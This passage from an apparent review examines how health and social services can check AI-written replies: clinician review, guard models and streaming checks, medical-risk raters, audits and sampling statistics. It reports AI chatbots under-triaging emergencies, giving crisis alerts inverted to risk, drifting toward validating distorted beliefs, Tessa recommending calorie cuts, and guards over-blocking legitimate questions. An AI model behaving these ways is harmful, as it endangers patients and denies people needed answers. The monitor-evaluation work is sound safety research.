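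In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The review cites two 2025 studies for this figure: a case report by Biro and colleagues, and Foo and colleagues' comparison of scribes in mock general-practice consultations. At that rate, a doctor saves 5.5 minutes on a note that would take her ten minutes to write herself, but only 30 seconds on one that would take five.

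Most before-and-after studies in real clinics found that doctors spent less time on notes, but few had a control group. A 2025 randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues compared two commercial scribes with usual care. The changes in time were modest, and only one product did better than usual care. O'Kane and colleagues also found that savings were more consistent in studies whose authors declared financial ties to the product. Those results may be right, but a clinic would be unwise to base its budget on them. Scribes probably save some time for some doctors, by an amount that depends on the product and on how the doctor works.

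It is less clear how many errors the doctor's review removes. The same paper reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but these figures come from a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues of dictated documents, which were transcribed by speech-recognition software and corrected by professional transcriptionists. A doctor who dictates has already decided what the note should contain, and the software only has to transcribe her words. An AI scribe also selects what to include, and its note is checked by a busy clinician. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well doctors correct AI-written notes today.

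Rates cited by O'Kane and colleagues suggest that AI invents about 1.5% of the sentences in those notes, and that 44% of the invented sentences are serious errors, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. For 30-sentence notes, that would be roughly one serious invention in every five notes. AI also left out about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts, and one in six of those omissions was serious. As with messages, a doctor is more likely to overlook an omission, such as a missing allergy, than an invented symptom.

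### Social-work notes

The clinic figures don't transfer directly to social work, where recording conditions are often worse. O'Kane and colleagues report that transcription is less accurate when several people speak, when the room is noisy, and for non-native speakers. A home visit can easily involve all three. Attributing remarks to the right person also matters more in social work. A note that gets every word right but attributes a mother's remark to her teenage son could change a decision about the family.

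Suppose a social worker would need 45 minutes to write up an hour's visit. If she checks the AI's draft from memory in ten minutes and edits it in another ten, she saves 25 minutes. If she has to listen to the whole recording to confirm who said what, checking takes an hour, and with the same editing she spends 25 minutes more than if she had written the note herself. These numbers are invented, but the contrast would hold for any tool whose output somebody has to compare with a full recording.

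The recording may have been deleted by the time of a later check. According to the review, retention varies by product, and automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects the family's privacy but removes the best evidence for checking the note. As a compromise, the social worker could read the whole note on the day of the visit and listen only to the passages that could affect a decision, such as a disclosure of abuse. The person concerned could also read the note, which takes little of the social worker's time and may reveal errors that she would miss.

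### Why staff feel relief that timings don't show

In the Stanford pilot, clinicians' task load and work exhaustion fell significantly, although their time in the inbox did not change. Clinicians in another pilot in the systematic review seemed to recognise this difference, as 72% believed drafts could reduce their mental load but only 41% believed drafts could reduce their time in the inbox. In the largest multi-site survey on AI scribes that O'Kane and colleagues found, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%.

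One explanation is that starting a reply may take less mental effort with a draft, as Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest, even if finishing it takes just as long. The drafts' tone may also help. A San Diego physician liked their empathy because it felt better to send a kind message, which could matter a good deal after dozens of messages in an evening.

Part of the effect may come from who answered the surveys. Only 73 of the 162 Stanford clinicians completed the surveys both before and after the pilot, and the San Diego physicians were volunteers. Clinicians who found the drafts useless had less reason to take part or keep responding.

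The work may also feel easier because the clinician thinks less. If she accepts the AI's account of a problem, she no longer has to work out her own. Some of her relief would then come from the same lack of thought that leads reviewers to miss errors. A hospital that already tests its reviewers with planted errors could check for this by comparing the share each clinician catches with the relief she reports.

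Relief is worth having even if it saves no time, because exhausted staff make mistakes and leave their jobs. But this relief can easily be lost. If a manager treats it as spare time and gives each clinician more messages, the workload rises while each message takes as long as before.

### What patients lose by waiting

Staff time also determines how many people get an answer. If the invented service has only 300 staff hours a day, staff writing by hand can answer 6,000 of the 10,000 messages. With AI drafts and the one-minute check, they can answer all 10,000. With a careful check of 2.2 minutes, they can answer only 6,000, the same number as by hand, and 4,000 people get no reply.

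The careful check does prevent errors. If the quick check catches a third of faulty replies, 67 a day reach patients. If the careful check catches 80%, which is an assumption, 12 of the 60 faulty replies among the 6,000 get through. That is 55 fewer errors a day, but 4,000 people go unanswered, or about 73 for each error prevented. This may well be a good trade if those 73 wanted to move an appointment, but it probably isn't if several had new symptoms.

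A study that measured only minutes per reply would miss the backlog of people waiting for one. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* describes a clinic that received 400 to 500 calls a day and often had more than 500 unresolved messages. Waits discouraged patients from following through on appointment requests. In the 86 days after the practice introduced an AI call system in March 2026, the backlog fell below ten messages, and the share of requests resolved the same day rose from under half to over 90%. This before-and-after account has no comparison group, and a resolved request was not necessarily answered correctly.

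Answering messages also takes time from other care, including care for people who are not yet patients and so do not appear in the inbox. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that a higher volume of messages reduced clinicians' capacity to take on new patients.

At night, a short check can cause a long delay. If a patient writes at 11 p.m. and a nurse takes one minute to approve the reply at 8 a.m., the patient has waited nine hours. She may instead ask a general chatbot that has no access to her chart, in which case holding back the clinic's reply has not protected her from unchecked advice.

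### Whether delay is itself a harm

People who want faster release argue that a service should count the harm done by waiting as well as the harm done by errors. If 1% of the invented service's replies contain an error and reviewers catch a third of those errors, the service holds 300 replies for each error it stops. Holding every reply is then worthwhile only if an average error does more than 300 times as much harm as an average delay. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the threshold falls to 125 times.

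For routine portal messages, this condition is often easy to meet. Waiting a few hours for advice about a vaccination does almost no harm, while a wrong dose can put someone in hospital. But averages can mislead, because if one of the 300 patients has chest pain and waits until morning, that delay may do more harm than the error the reviewer caught. Sorting messages by urgency reduces this risk without releasing any unchecked advice. The scoping review describes one live deployment of software that routed messages automatically, with shorter response times and fewer staff interactions.

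The main reply to this argument is that fast but wrong advice can be worse than none. A patient who is wrongly told that her symptoms are probably harmless may stop looking for help. If she had heard nothing, worry might have led her to phone a nurse or go to an emergency department.

This is convincing for someone who would otherwise seek care. It is weaker for someone who has no doctor to call, or who would give up after an unanswered message, since silence can also lead a person to do nothing. The content of the reply matters as well. A patient mistakenly told to seek urgent care may lose an evening, pay a bill and add to the crowd in an emergency department, but one mistakenly told that she can wait may miss the hours in which treatment would have worked. The case for checking a reply before it is sent is therefore much stronger when the reply reassures the patient than when it sends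 her to get help.

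## Can software check every reply as it is written?

Software can check every reply in a text chat without a delay that most people would notice. It can probably keep up with voice calls too, though with less time to spare. It is much less clear whether these fast checks recognise the errors that matter in care. Developers train them to detect harmful topics, but many errors in health and social services are ordinary-looking sentences that are wrong for the patient.

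### How a guard model classifies a finished reply

A guard model receives a single text containing an instruction that defines what is unacceptable, the patient's message, and the AI's reply. Like any language model, it calculates how likely each possible next word is. Its developers have trained it to give a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", as the next word. The software withholds the reply if the probability of "unsafe" is above the service's threshold, and otherwise sends it.

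This is quick because a language model can read a whole text at once but must write one token, or word-fragment, at a time, and a guard that outputs only a verdict writes very little. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed several guards, running eight inputs at once. Meta's Llama Guard 3-8B took 29 milliseconds per input. GuardReasoner-8B, which writes about 270 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, took 792 milliseconds.

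Guard models don't seem to need written reasoning to be accurate, at least on general safety tests. The tests used F1, a score out of 100 that falls with missed faults and false alarms. When judging AI replies, GuardReasoner-8B, which reasons in writing, scored 81 and Llama Guard 3-8B scored 65. But Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which gives its verdict directly, also scored 81 and took 64 milliseconds.

Software can also act on a verdict at once and file the written explanation for a later audit. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a guard that gives its verdict first and its reasons afterwards. The median time to a verdict on text was 65 milliseconds, and the full explanation took 653. All three authors work for FutureAGI, the company behind Protect, so these are the developer's own figures.

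Software that takes 65 milliseconds to check a reply would need about 11 minutes of computing to check all 10,000 daily replies in the invented service, while human reviewers would need 167 hours.

### How a streaming check keeps up with the writing

A guard that needs the finished reply can't start until the AI has stopped writing. At 20 tokens a second, a 160-token reply takes eight seconds to write, and the person would see an empty screen during that time. A streaming check screens the reply as it is written, so the service can show the early sentences sooner.

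In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that holds each sentence in a hidden buffer until a guard model has checked it. While the AI writes its second sentence, the guard reads the person's message and the first sentence. If the verdict is "safe", the software displays the first sentence, and the guard reads the first two sentences together while the AI writes the third. If the verdict is "unsafe", the software stops the AI, and the person never sees the sentence that triggered the stop.

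Users don't notice a delay from the guard as long as it finishes each check before the AI completes the next sentence. In the researchers' test, a check took 36 milliseconds and the average piece of text was about 10 tokens long, so the guard would fall behind only if the AI wrote faster than about 280 tokens a second. The table shows how much time three ways of checking added to a reply.

| When the guard checks | Added time at 20 to 160 tokens a second | Added time at 320 tokens a second |
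|---|---|---|
| Once, after the whole reply | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| After each sentence, while the AI waits | 576 ms | 576 ms |
| After each sentence, while the AI writes the next | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

At the slower speeds, only the last check adds a wait, because the earlier checks run while the AI is still writing. The figures come from a simulation that replayed stored replies with an average of 16 pieces each. A live service where many people share hardware could be slower. The figures also cover only the delay at the end of the reply. At the start, the person waits for a whole sentence instead of a single word, which adds about half a second at 20 tokens a second.

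Software can even check every token before releasing it, as *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does. It estimates the risk from numerical states that the writing model has already computed, so it doesn't need to reread the text. In a test with a 1,000-token prompt on one graphics processor handling a single request, the check added 2.33 milliseconds per token. This raised the total time for a 1,024-token reply from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds, or about 12%. The text would still appear at about 47 tokens a second, faster than people read. But a clinic that rents access to a chatbot usually can't see the model's internal states, so only the company that runs the model could add this check.

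Frequent checks create more opportunities for false alarms. If each check had a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging an acceptable reply, and the checks were independent, 16 checks would stop 7.7% of acceptable replies. Real checks are not independent, since each one covers the earlier sentences again. But incomplete text can mislead a guard trained on complete replies. On a test set built by Yu and colleagues, three guards of this kind flagged between 45% and 59% of the acceptable replies at some point.

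SentGuard's developers trained it on partial replies to avoid this problem. Averaged over five test sets, it caught 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of acceptable ones. Developers tend to report good results for their own guards, so a rival's comparison is useful. Wei and colleagues retrained SentGuard for their own tests and found that ADTGuard did better on four test sets and SentGuard on the fifth.

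### Voice calls

People on a phone call usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, and a longer silence can make a caller think the line has dropped. The check has to share that gap with the software that recognises the caller's speech, writes a reply and turns it into sound. Protect can process sound directly, and Avinash and colleagues report that it took a median of 105 milliseconds to reach a verdict, but more than 321 milliseconds for 5% of recordings. At that rate, about one reply in a call with 20 replies would be delayed that long.

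If the AI writes its reply as text before speaking, the service can check the text instead, which is faster. Time is tightest in the pause before the first words. After the first sentence, the service has plenty of time, because speech at 150 words a minute uses only three or four tokens a second and the AI and the guard soon get far ahead of the voice. Software can replace a mistake in text on a screen, but it can't take back a sentence that the caller has heard.

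Some AI systems produce sound directly, without writing text first. Yu and colleagues point out that this output has no explicit sentence boundaries, so a sentence-by-sentence check would need a new way to divide it.

The caller's speech matters too, but converting it to text loses the tone of voice. On a helpline, slurred or tearful speech may be the most important sign that something is wrong. Protect's developers trained it on sound to preserve such signals. But they made the recordings by having software read texts aloud in different accents and emotions, and they gave each recording the same label as its text. The training data therefore contained no example in which the tone changed the label.

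### Harmful topics and clinical errors

A fast guard is only useful if it recognises the errors. Protect covers toxicity, sexism, privacy and attempts to manipulate the AI with hidden instructions. SentGuard covers eight categories of harm and is meant to stop content such as illegal activities, privacy violations and unsafe operational details. This training would not teach a guard to recognise that a politely worded reply gives a dose ten times too high.

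Different errors also require different information, as these examples show.

| Error in the reply | What a checker needs to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Encouragement to self-harm | The reply |
| A dose too high for any adult | The reply and a drug reference |
| A dose too high for this patient | The patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines |
| A false statement about a test result | The patient's chart |
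| Reassurance about symptoms of an emergency | The patient's message and clinical judgement |
| A missing warning or question | The patient's message and knowledge of what a clinician would have added |

General guard models are suited to detecting encouragement of self-harm. Ordinary software can, without AI, catch a dose too high for any adult by comparing the number with a fixed limit. Detecting the other errors requires access to the record, clinical judgement or both.

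A streaming check is particularly weak at catching omissions, such as a missing warning. Partway through a reply, the AI may still be about to add the warning, so the check has no reason to stop it. By the time the reply ends without the warning, the person has read almost all of it. Stopping a reply midway can also create an omission. If the check allows "you can take another tablet tonight" and then stops the AI as it lists the people who must not take one, the person is left with advice more dangerous than the full reply.

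For clinical advice, it may therefore be better to hold the complete reply and check it once. This delays a 160-token reply by eight seconds if the model writes 20 tokens a second, and by one second if it writes 160. In a text chat about symptoms, the delay seems acceptable. On a voice call, eight seconds of silence would be too long.

### Software that rates medical risk

A more direct approach is to ask a capable AI model whether a reply is medically sound. Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues tested this in *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* (*JMIR Medical Informatics*, 2026). They used 226 patient questions with chatbot answers, professionally translated from Japanese into English. Experts had labelled each answer for medical, ethical and legal risk, where medical risk meant inaccurate medical information. The researchers kept 126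 of the pairs for the final test.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated each answer in three stages. In the first, one copy of the model judged all three risks. In the second, three copies took the roles of specialists, such as a neurologist for the medical risk, and judged one risk each. For this stage, the software retrieved relevant passages from a database of translated Japanese law, a health ministry document and Wikipedia. In the third, another copy compared the earlier judgements and made the final decision.

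The system classified all three risks correctly for 76 of the 126 answers. It performed worst on medical risk, where it missed 4 risky answers and wrongly flagged 37 acceptable ones. Together with the reported precision and recall, these counts imply that 51 answers were medically risky and 75 were acceptable. The system therefore caught about 92% of the risky answers but also flagged about 49% of the acceptable ones.

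The specialists and the retrieved passages did not clearly make the system better at telling good answers from bad ones. A simpler version without them missed 11 risky answers and wrongly flagged 30 acceptable ones. With them, the system caught seven more risky answers but also raised seven more false alarms. That could still suit a service that is most worried about missed errors.

Ordinary clinical phrases, such as "ligament damage", "typical symptoms" and "rheumatism", triggered most of the false alarms on medical risk. The answers that the software missed tended to be incomplete. One recommended an adhesive pad for a blister without first telling the patient to clean the wound. Human reviewers also have difficulty spotting omissions.

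The experts' labels were also open to dispute. A nurse rated how much harm five commonly misclassified answers could do. The nurse judged that the two types of answer the software had missed posed a minimal or minor risk. But the nurse gave a moderate risk rating to an answer about rheumatism that the experts had labelled acceptable, because it suggested an easy recovery without a proper diagnosis. At least one of the software's "false alarms" may therefore have been a reasonable warning.

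With the same error rates, a check on the invented service would catch 92 of the day's 100 faulty replies and flag nearly 4,900 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. These figures are rough because the test was small, the model is old and its answers can vary between runs. Newer models may do better. The method also runs a large model at least five times, in three successive stages, which would probably take several seconds per reply. That delay is acceptable for a portal message but not for a voice call.

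### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

Newer AI models can also misjudge urgency. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, soon after its launch in January 2026 and published the results in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study design. The team wrote 60 patient scenarios across 21 specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians independently rated each case's urgency using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers then collected 960 responses by running each scenario under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender or insurance.

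ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, according to Lin in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. In cases of diabetic ketoacidosis and impending respiratory failure, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of an immediate trip to the emergency department. It also recommended overly urgent care in 65% of non-urgent cases. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency and recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions.

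The chatbot was much more likely to recommend less urgent care when people played down the symptoms. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for this shift. At that ratio, if a scenario had a 10% chance of the shift, the chance would rise to about 57% when someone played down the symptoms. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect.

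In this test, ChatGPT Health wrote advice rather than checking it. A similar model used as a checker might well have the same weakness, since it would also have to judge urgency from the patient's description. A checker that makes the same mistakes as the model writing the replies will tend to approve replies it should stop.

A reply that contradicts itself looks easier to catch, because a checker could find the contradiction without the patient's chart. In an asthma scenario, the chatbot wrote in its explanation that the patient had early signs of respiratory failure, yet it advised the patient to wait. A simple rule might be to hold any reply that names a danger sign but does not recommend urgent care. This would not help when the AI fails to mention the danger.

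The test used written scenarios and took place at a single point in time. The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, so they are less varied than responses to 960 separate cases would be. OpenAI made the product more widely available in July 2026 and may have changed it since the test, so the 52% may not be its current error rate. Mount Sinai reports that the team plans to test updated versions.

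Checking replies is also difficult because real patients leave things out. Lin describes a British trial in which 1,298 adults worked through medical scenarios with either a chatbot or a source of their choice, usually a search engine. Given the full scenario, the chatbots identified 95% of the conditions. When participants described the scenarios in their own words, the figure fell to 34%. Participants often did not provide enough information for a diagnosis. A check limited to the message and the reply would therefore approve a reply that fits the message but is wrong for the patient.

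### Real-time crisis detection

Crisis-detection software usually checks both the person's messages and the AI's replies. If it finds signs of suicidal thoughts, it can display a helpline number or bring in a human while the person is still in the conversation.

ChatGPT Health should direct people at high risk to the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the *Nature Medicine* study, told Mount Sinai that its alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk" in the test. They appeared more reliably when a person had not thought about how to harm themselves than when they had identified a method. Clinicians treat a specific plan as a sign of more immediate danger.

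This is worse than simply missing some cases, because staff who regularly saw alerts for people at lower risk could easily conclude that the system worked, and might watch less closely for the people it missed. A service can test for this failure with pairs of messages that are identical except that one includes a specific plan. If the alert appears only for the message without the plan, the service should not rely on the alert.

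A false crisis alert usually does less harm than a false block if the software adds the helpline number and lets the conversation continue, so a service can accept more false alerts than false blocks. But someone who receives a helpline number each time they mention feeling low may stop mentioning it, which would leave the AI and any human reviewer with less information.

### How many good replies a check flags

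Suppose the invented service finds a check with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, much better than the one in the JMIR study. The day's 10,000 replies would then divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies | 90 | 10 |
| Acceptable replies | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 |

The check reduces the number of errors that reach people from 100 to 10, while the doctors in the simulation would have let 67 through. But if the software blocks everything it flags, it withholds 5.5 good replies for every faulty one. A service could avoid this by having a person review flagged replies, though this would delay them.

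A lower false alarm rate would help more than higher sensitivity. If the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, the check would flag 99 acceptable replies instead of 495, and nearly half of its flags would be correct. If sensitivity rose from 90% to 100%, the check would catch ten more errors but would still flag 495 acceptable replies.

False alarms add up in a long conversation. If each acceptable reply has an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, 64% of conversations with 20 such replies will be interrupted at least once. At a 1% chance, 18% will be. A rate that seems minor for single portal messages can therefore make a chat service frustrating to use.

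No study described here has shown that software can recognise clinical errors with 90% sensitivity and only 5% false alarms. SentGuard's averages are close to these figures, but they are for detecting harmful topics. A vendor could quote them accurately to a clinic that wants to catch wrong doses, and the clinic would learn almost nothing about how well the guard catches wrong doses.

### What blocking does to usefulness

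False alarms affect some people more than others. A parent may ask how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler, and a person who uses drugs may ask how to inject more safely. The right answers to both contain many of the same words as a harmful reply, whereas a message about moving an appointment contains nothing that resembles a harmful topic. The average false alarm rate could therefore be low even if the software repeatedly blocks replies to people with the most serious questions.

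A guard's false-alarm rate also varies a good deal with the kind of text. SentGuard wrongly flagged between 4% and 5% of acceptable replies on some test sets, but 15% on another. On XSTest, which is designed to reveal excessive caution, Llama Guard 3-8B flagged 15% of acceptable replies, while a streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged less than 4%. None of these test sets consists of clinical messages, so a clinic cannot assume its own rate will be near the average.

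Part of the problem may lie in the training data. Avinash and colleagues examined public datasets of harmful text and found that many labels reflected keywords instead of meaning. They had another AI model reassess the labels and checked samples of its work themselves. This changed 10,079 text labels, about 21% of the total, and 9,738 of those changes were from unacceptable to acceptable. A guard trained on the original labels would learn to treat many harmless texts as harmful because of a single word.

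When software blocks a good reply, some people may ask again without the word that seemed to cause the problem. If that word was "overdose" or "suicide", the new message lacks the most important information. Others may give up or turn to a general chatbot, as they might when a human check is slow.

In social work, over-blocking could remove AI's help where accurate wording matters most. A note about suspected abuse has to record what a child said in plain and sometimes disturbing terms. If a guard rejects that draft, the social worker has to write the note by hand. If the AI rewrites it in milder words and the guard accepts it, the note may no longer show how serious the disclosure was. A guard for such notes should probably check for unsupported or altered statements rather than disturbing content.

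A service can measure over-blocking before it turns a guard on by running the guard on several hundred past replies that clinicians have judged acceptable and counting how many the guard would have withheld. With 300 replies and a true rate of 5%, the result would usually fall between about 2.5% and 7.5%. The sample should include plenty of replies about overdoses, self-harm, sexual health and abuse, because almost any guard would withhold very little from a sample made up mostly of replies to appointment requests.

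## What does review after the fact find, and what does the delay cost?

A reviewer who reads yesterday's conversations can notice faults that a check of one reply misses, because she can read whole conversations and compare them with thousands of others. But people have already read those replies, and some have acted on them. If she reads only a random sample, she may take days or months to find a fault.

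### Harm that builds over a conversation

A man might tell a chatbot, over a dozen messages, that his neighbours are sending him secret signals, and each warm reply might take his account a little more for granted. A guard model checking any one reply would find only sympathy. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) argues that chatbots often cross boundaries in this way, by gradually offering too much reassurance or taking on a role that resembles clinical authority. It also suggests that the best current models already filter out obviously dangerous conversations, but that claim rests on informal testing, and the unreliable crisis alerts in ChatGPT Health are evidence against it.

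*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how risk changed during 810 simulated conversations. An AI model played a user with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder, or insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. The user also had one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree with a distorted belief or help with a risky action. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, for up to ten exchanges. Another AI model scored every reply on 13 measures, including an overall score for concerning behaviour from 1 to 10.

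The AI's concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Simulated users with the same aims but no mental illness received less concerning replies. Some conversations stayed low-risk throughout. Others recovered after a period of concerning replies, so a reviewer who read only the ending could miss the harm.

Part of the increase probably comes from the study's design. The researchers instructed a model playing the user to steer towards a failure, and the conversation ended early if that model flagged one. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns that the results are not estimates of how often such conversations occur in ordinary use. The researchers also tested the models without the extra safeguards that companies may add to their products.

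The automated scores are a rough guide to clinical judgement. Twenty-seven clinicians rated samples of the same exchanges, and their ratings correlated with the software's at 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. When two clinicians rated the same exchange, their ratings correlated at only 0.41. The software therefore matched a clinician about as well as another clinician did, but a service that relies on one reviewer's opinion of a subtle conversation can expect a second reviewer to disagree fairly often.

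The researchers also tested whether one better reply could change the rest of a conversation. They found the first reply that scored at least 7, replaced it with a calmer version and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and a difference remained over five further exchanges. If the reported coefficient is in points on the ten-point scale, the lasting difference was small, at about 0.4 points.

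Still, the result suggests that the best time to intervene is during the conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues propose software that scores each exchange as it happens and edits a worrying reply before the user sees it. This would be real-time screening that takes earlier messages into account. Drift within a conversation is therefore a reason to check more than one reply at a time, and only partly a reason to review afterwards. A cruder remedy is to limit conversation length, as Microsoft did for a while with its Bing chatbot in 2023.

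### Patterns across users, groups and updates

A faster check can't easily compare conversations as well as batch screening can. Suppose the AI tells patients to fast before a blood test that doesn't require it. One such reply looks like a minor slip, but if a reviewer finds twenty, the service probably has a wrong instruction somewhere and can correct it at the source. The reviewer can also search the logs for similar wording to find other patients who received the same advice.

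Reviewers have to read more replies to find unequal treatment of groups. Suppose errors appear in 1% of the invented service's replies to most patients, but in 2% of its replies to patients who write in a second language. A reviewer who always recognises errors would need to read about 2,300 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard. At 200 replies a day, that takes 23 days if she divides her reading equally between the groups. If she samples at random and the second group sends only 10% of the messages, it takes nearly three months.

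A quicker method is to send the AI pairs of messages that differ only in the patient's name, race or gender, as in a test of ChatGPT Health. This can reveal a difference in the AI's replies in an afternoon, but only if somebody thought to test for it. For example, patients who write in a second language may describe symptoms in ways the testers didn't anticipate.

A service that rents its AI may get a new version with different faults, so reviewers need to make a similar comparison after an update. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests, newer versions generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, but xAI's Grok models were an exception. If an update doubled the invented service's error rate from 1% to 2%, a reviewer would again need about 2,300 replies from before the update and 2,300 from after. Reading the second set at 200 a day would take about twelve days.

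Before an update goes live, a service can run the new version on a fixed set of test conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that developers may train their models on fixed tests, and the models then do well on those tests without necessarily improving elsewhere. A clinic can reduce this risk by writing its own test conversations and keeping them private.

Tessa, an American chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, shows what can happen when nobody catches such a change. Its designers had written its answers in advance, but Cass, the company that ran it, later added a feature that generated new ones. The National Eating Disorders Association offered Tessa on its website and planned to close its human-staffed helpline. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, published advice that Tessa had given her, which included counting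 calories and eating several hundred fewer a day. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder. The association then took Tessa offline.

Maxwell recognised the advice as dangerous and said so publicly. Someone in the middle of an eating disorder might have welcomed the same advice and told nobody. A service that waits for complaints therefore depends on users who are well enough to notice the fault. A specialist who read a sample of Tessa's conversations after the change might have found the problem earlier, depending on how often Tessa gave such advice.

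### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen replies and finds no errors. The service might still be making errors, because a random sample can miss them by luck. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent replies are all acceptable is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

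(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if a sample of 300 replies has no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty samples of that size would have no failures. The table applies the rule to the invented service, which sends 10,000 replies a day.

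| Random replies read, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Faulty replies a day that could remain | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 5 hours |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 20 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 500 hours |

The last row is a problem for any service whose worst errors are rare. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one person a day receives a dangerous reply, the reviewer would have to read for 500 hours without finding an error, and repeat the review after every major update.

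The rule also holds only if the reviewer recognises every error. If she catches a share *s* of the errors she reads, the bound becomes 3/(*ns*). The average doctor in the simulation missed two thirds of errors. A reviewer who misses the same share and finds no errors in 300 replies can rule out only failure rates above 3%. Replies from the same conversation also tend to share faults, so 300 replies from 30 conversations provide less evidence than one reply from each of 300 conversations.

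### How many people a fault reaches first

Suppose a new fault affects 1 in 500 of the invented service's replies, reaching 20 people a day. Each day a reviewer who always recognises the fault checks a random 2% of replies, or 200. Each faulty reply has a 1 in 50 chance of being checked, so on average the reviewer first finds the fault in the 50th faulty reply, about two and a half days after the fault begins.

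If the reviewer reads each day's sample after the day ends, the service learns of the fault slightly later. It learns after about three days on average, by which time about 60 people have received the fault. There is a 6% chance that the sample contains no case for a week, during which 140 people receive the fault.

The number of people a fault affects before a case enters the sample depends on the share of outputs sampled, not on how rare the fault is. If 2% are sampled, the average is 50 people. A rarer fault only takes longer to affect that many.

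| Share of replies read | Reading time a day | People affected, on average, before the sample contains a case | Days for a fault in 1 of 500 replies | Days for a fault in 1 of 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 hours | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 2% | 3.3 hours | 50 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 10% | 16.7 hours | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |

A faulty reply that leads fifty people to fast unnecessarily does little harm, but fifty is far too many if the reply discourages people with chest pain from seeking help. A manager who sees seven weeks of clean samples would have no reason to suspect the problem.

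These averages also assume that the reviewer never misses a case. If she has an independent one in three chance of noticing each case, the average rises from 50 people to 150. It could be higher still, because chances like these are often not independent. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that a drug's recommended dose has changed will approve the outdated dose every time.

A reviewer can reach faulty replies sooner, without working longer hours, by reading more of the risky replies and fewer of the others. Suppose 500 of the day's replies concern medicines, urgent symptoms or self-harm, and 15 of the 20 faulty replies are among them. A random 2% sample would include about ten of these 500. If the reviewer instead reads 150 of them and 50 of the other 9,500, an average of four or five people will have received a faulty reply by the time one enters her sample, compared with 50 under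 random sampling.

Faults in the other replies take longer to find. If a fault occurs only in answers about appointments, about 190 people would receive a faulty answer before one appeared in the sample. A service should therefore choose some of its sample at random, so that reviewers can find faults where nobody expected them.

The service must also correct for this uneven sampling when it estimates its overall error rate. Each risky reply in the sample stands for about 3.3 replies, while each ordinary one stands for 190. If the reviewer finds three errors among the 150 risky replies, she should estimate ten errors a day in that group. Finding no errors among the 50 ordinary replies is much weaker evidence, since by the rule of three up to 6% of all ordinary replies could still be faulty. Services that audit a sample of decisions, as Utah does with AI prescription renewals, need to state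 how they chose the sample, or their error rates can mislead.

### Software that chooses what people read

Software can make the reviewers' sample more useful by screening every transcript and flagging suspicious ones. In *SafetyScan*, Suffoletto and Preiksaitis (2025) tested such a tool on counselling conversations between an AI and young adults with hazardous drinking. They took 37 real transcripts in which human raters had found nothing of concern and made a copy of each. Into each copy they inserted one fault in the AI's counselling or one alarming client statement, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, an unsupported treatment recommendation or an invented detail about the client's past.

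SafetyScan, which uses a large language model, flagged 34 of the 37 altered transcripts (a sensitivity of 92%) and none of the originals. Because the sample was small, the true sensitivity for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 98%, and the false alarm rate could be as high as 8% by the rule of three. The preprint has not passed peer review.

The test also favours the software. A randomly generated sentence inserted into a clean conversation may clash with the surrounding text, while real faults often fit in well. Because each altered transcript contained only one bad statement, the test doesn't measure whether SafetyScan would recognise a conversation that goes wrong gradually.

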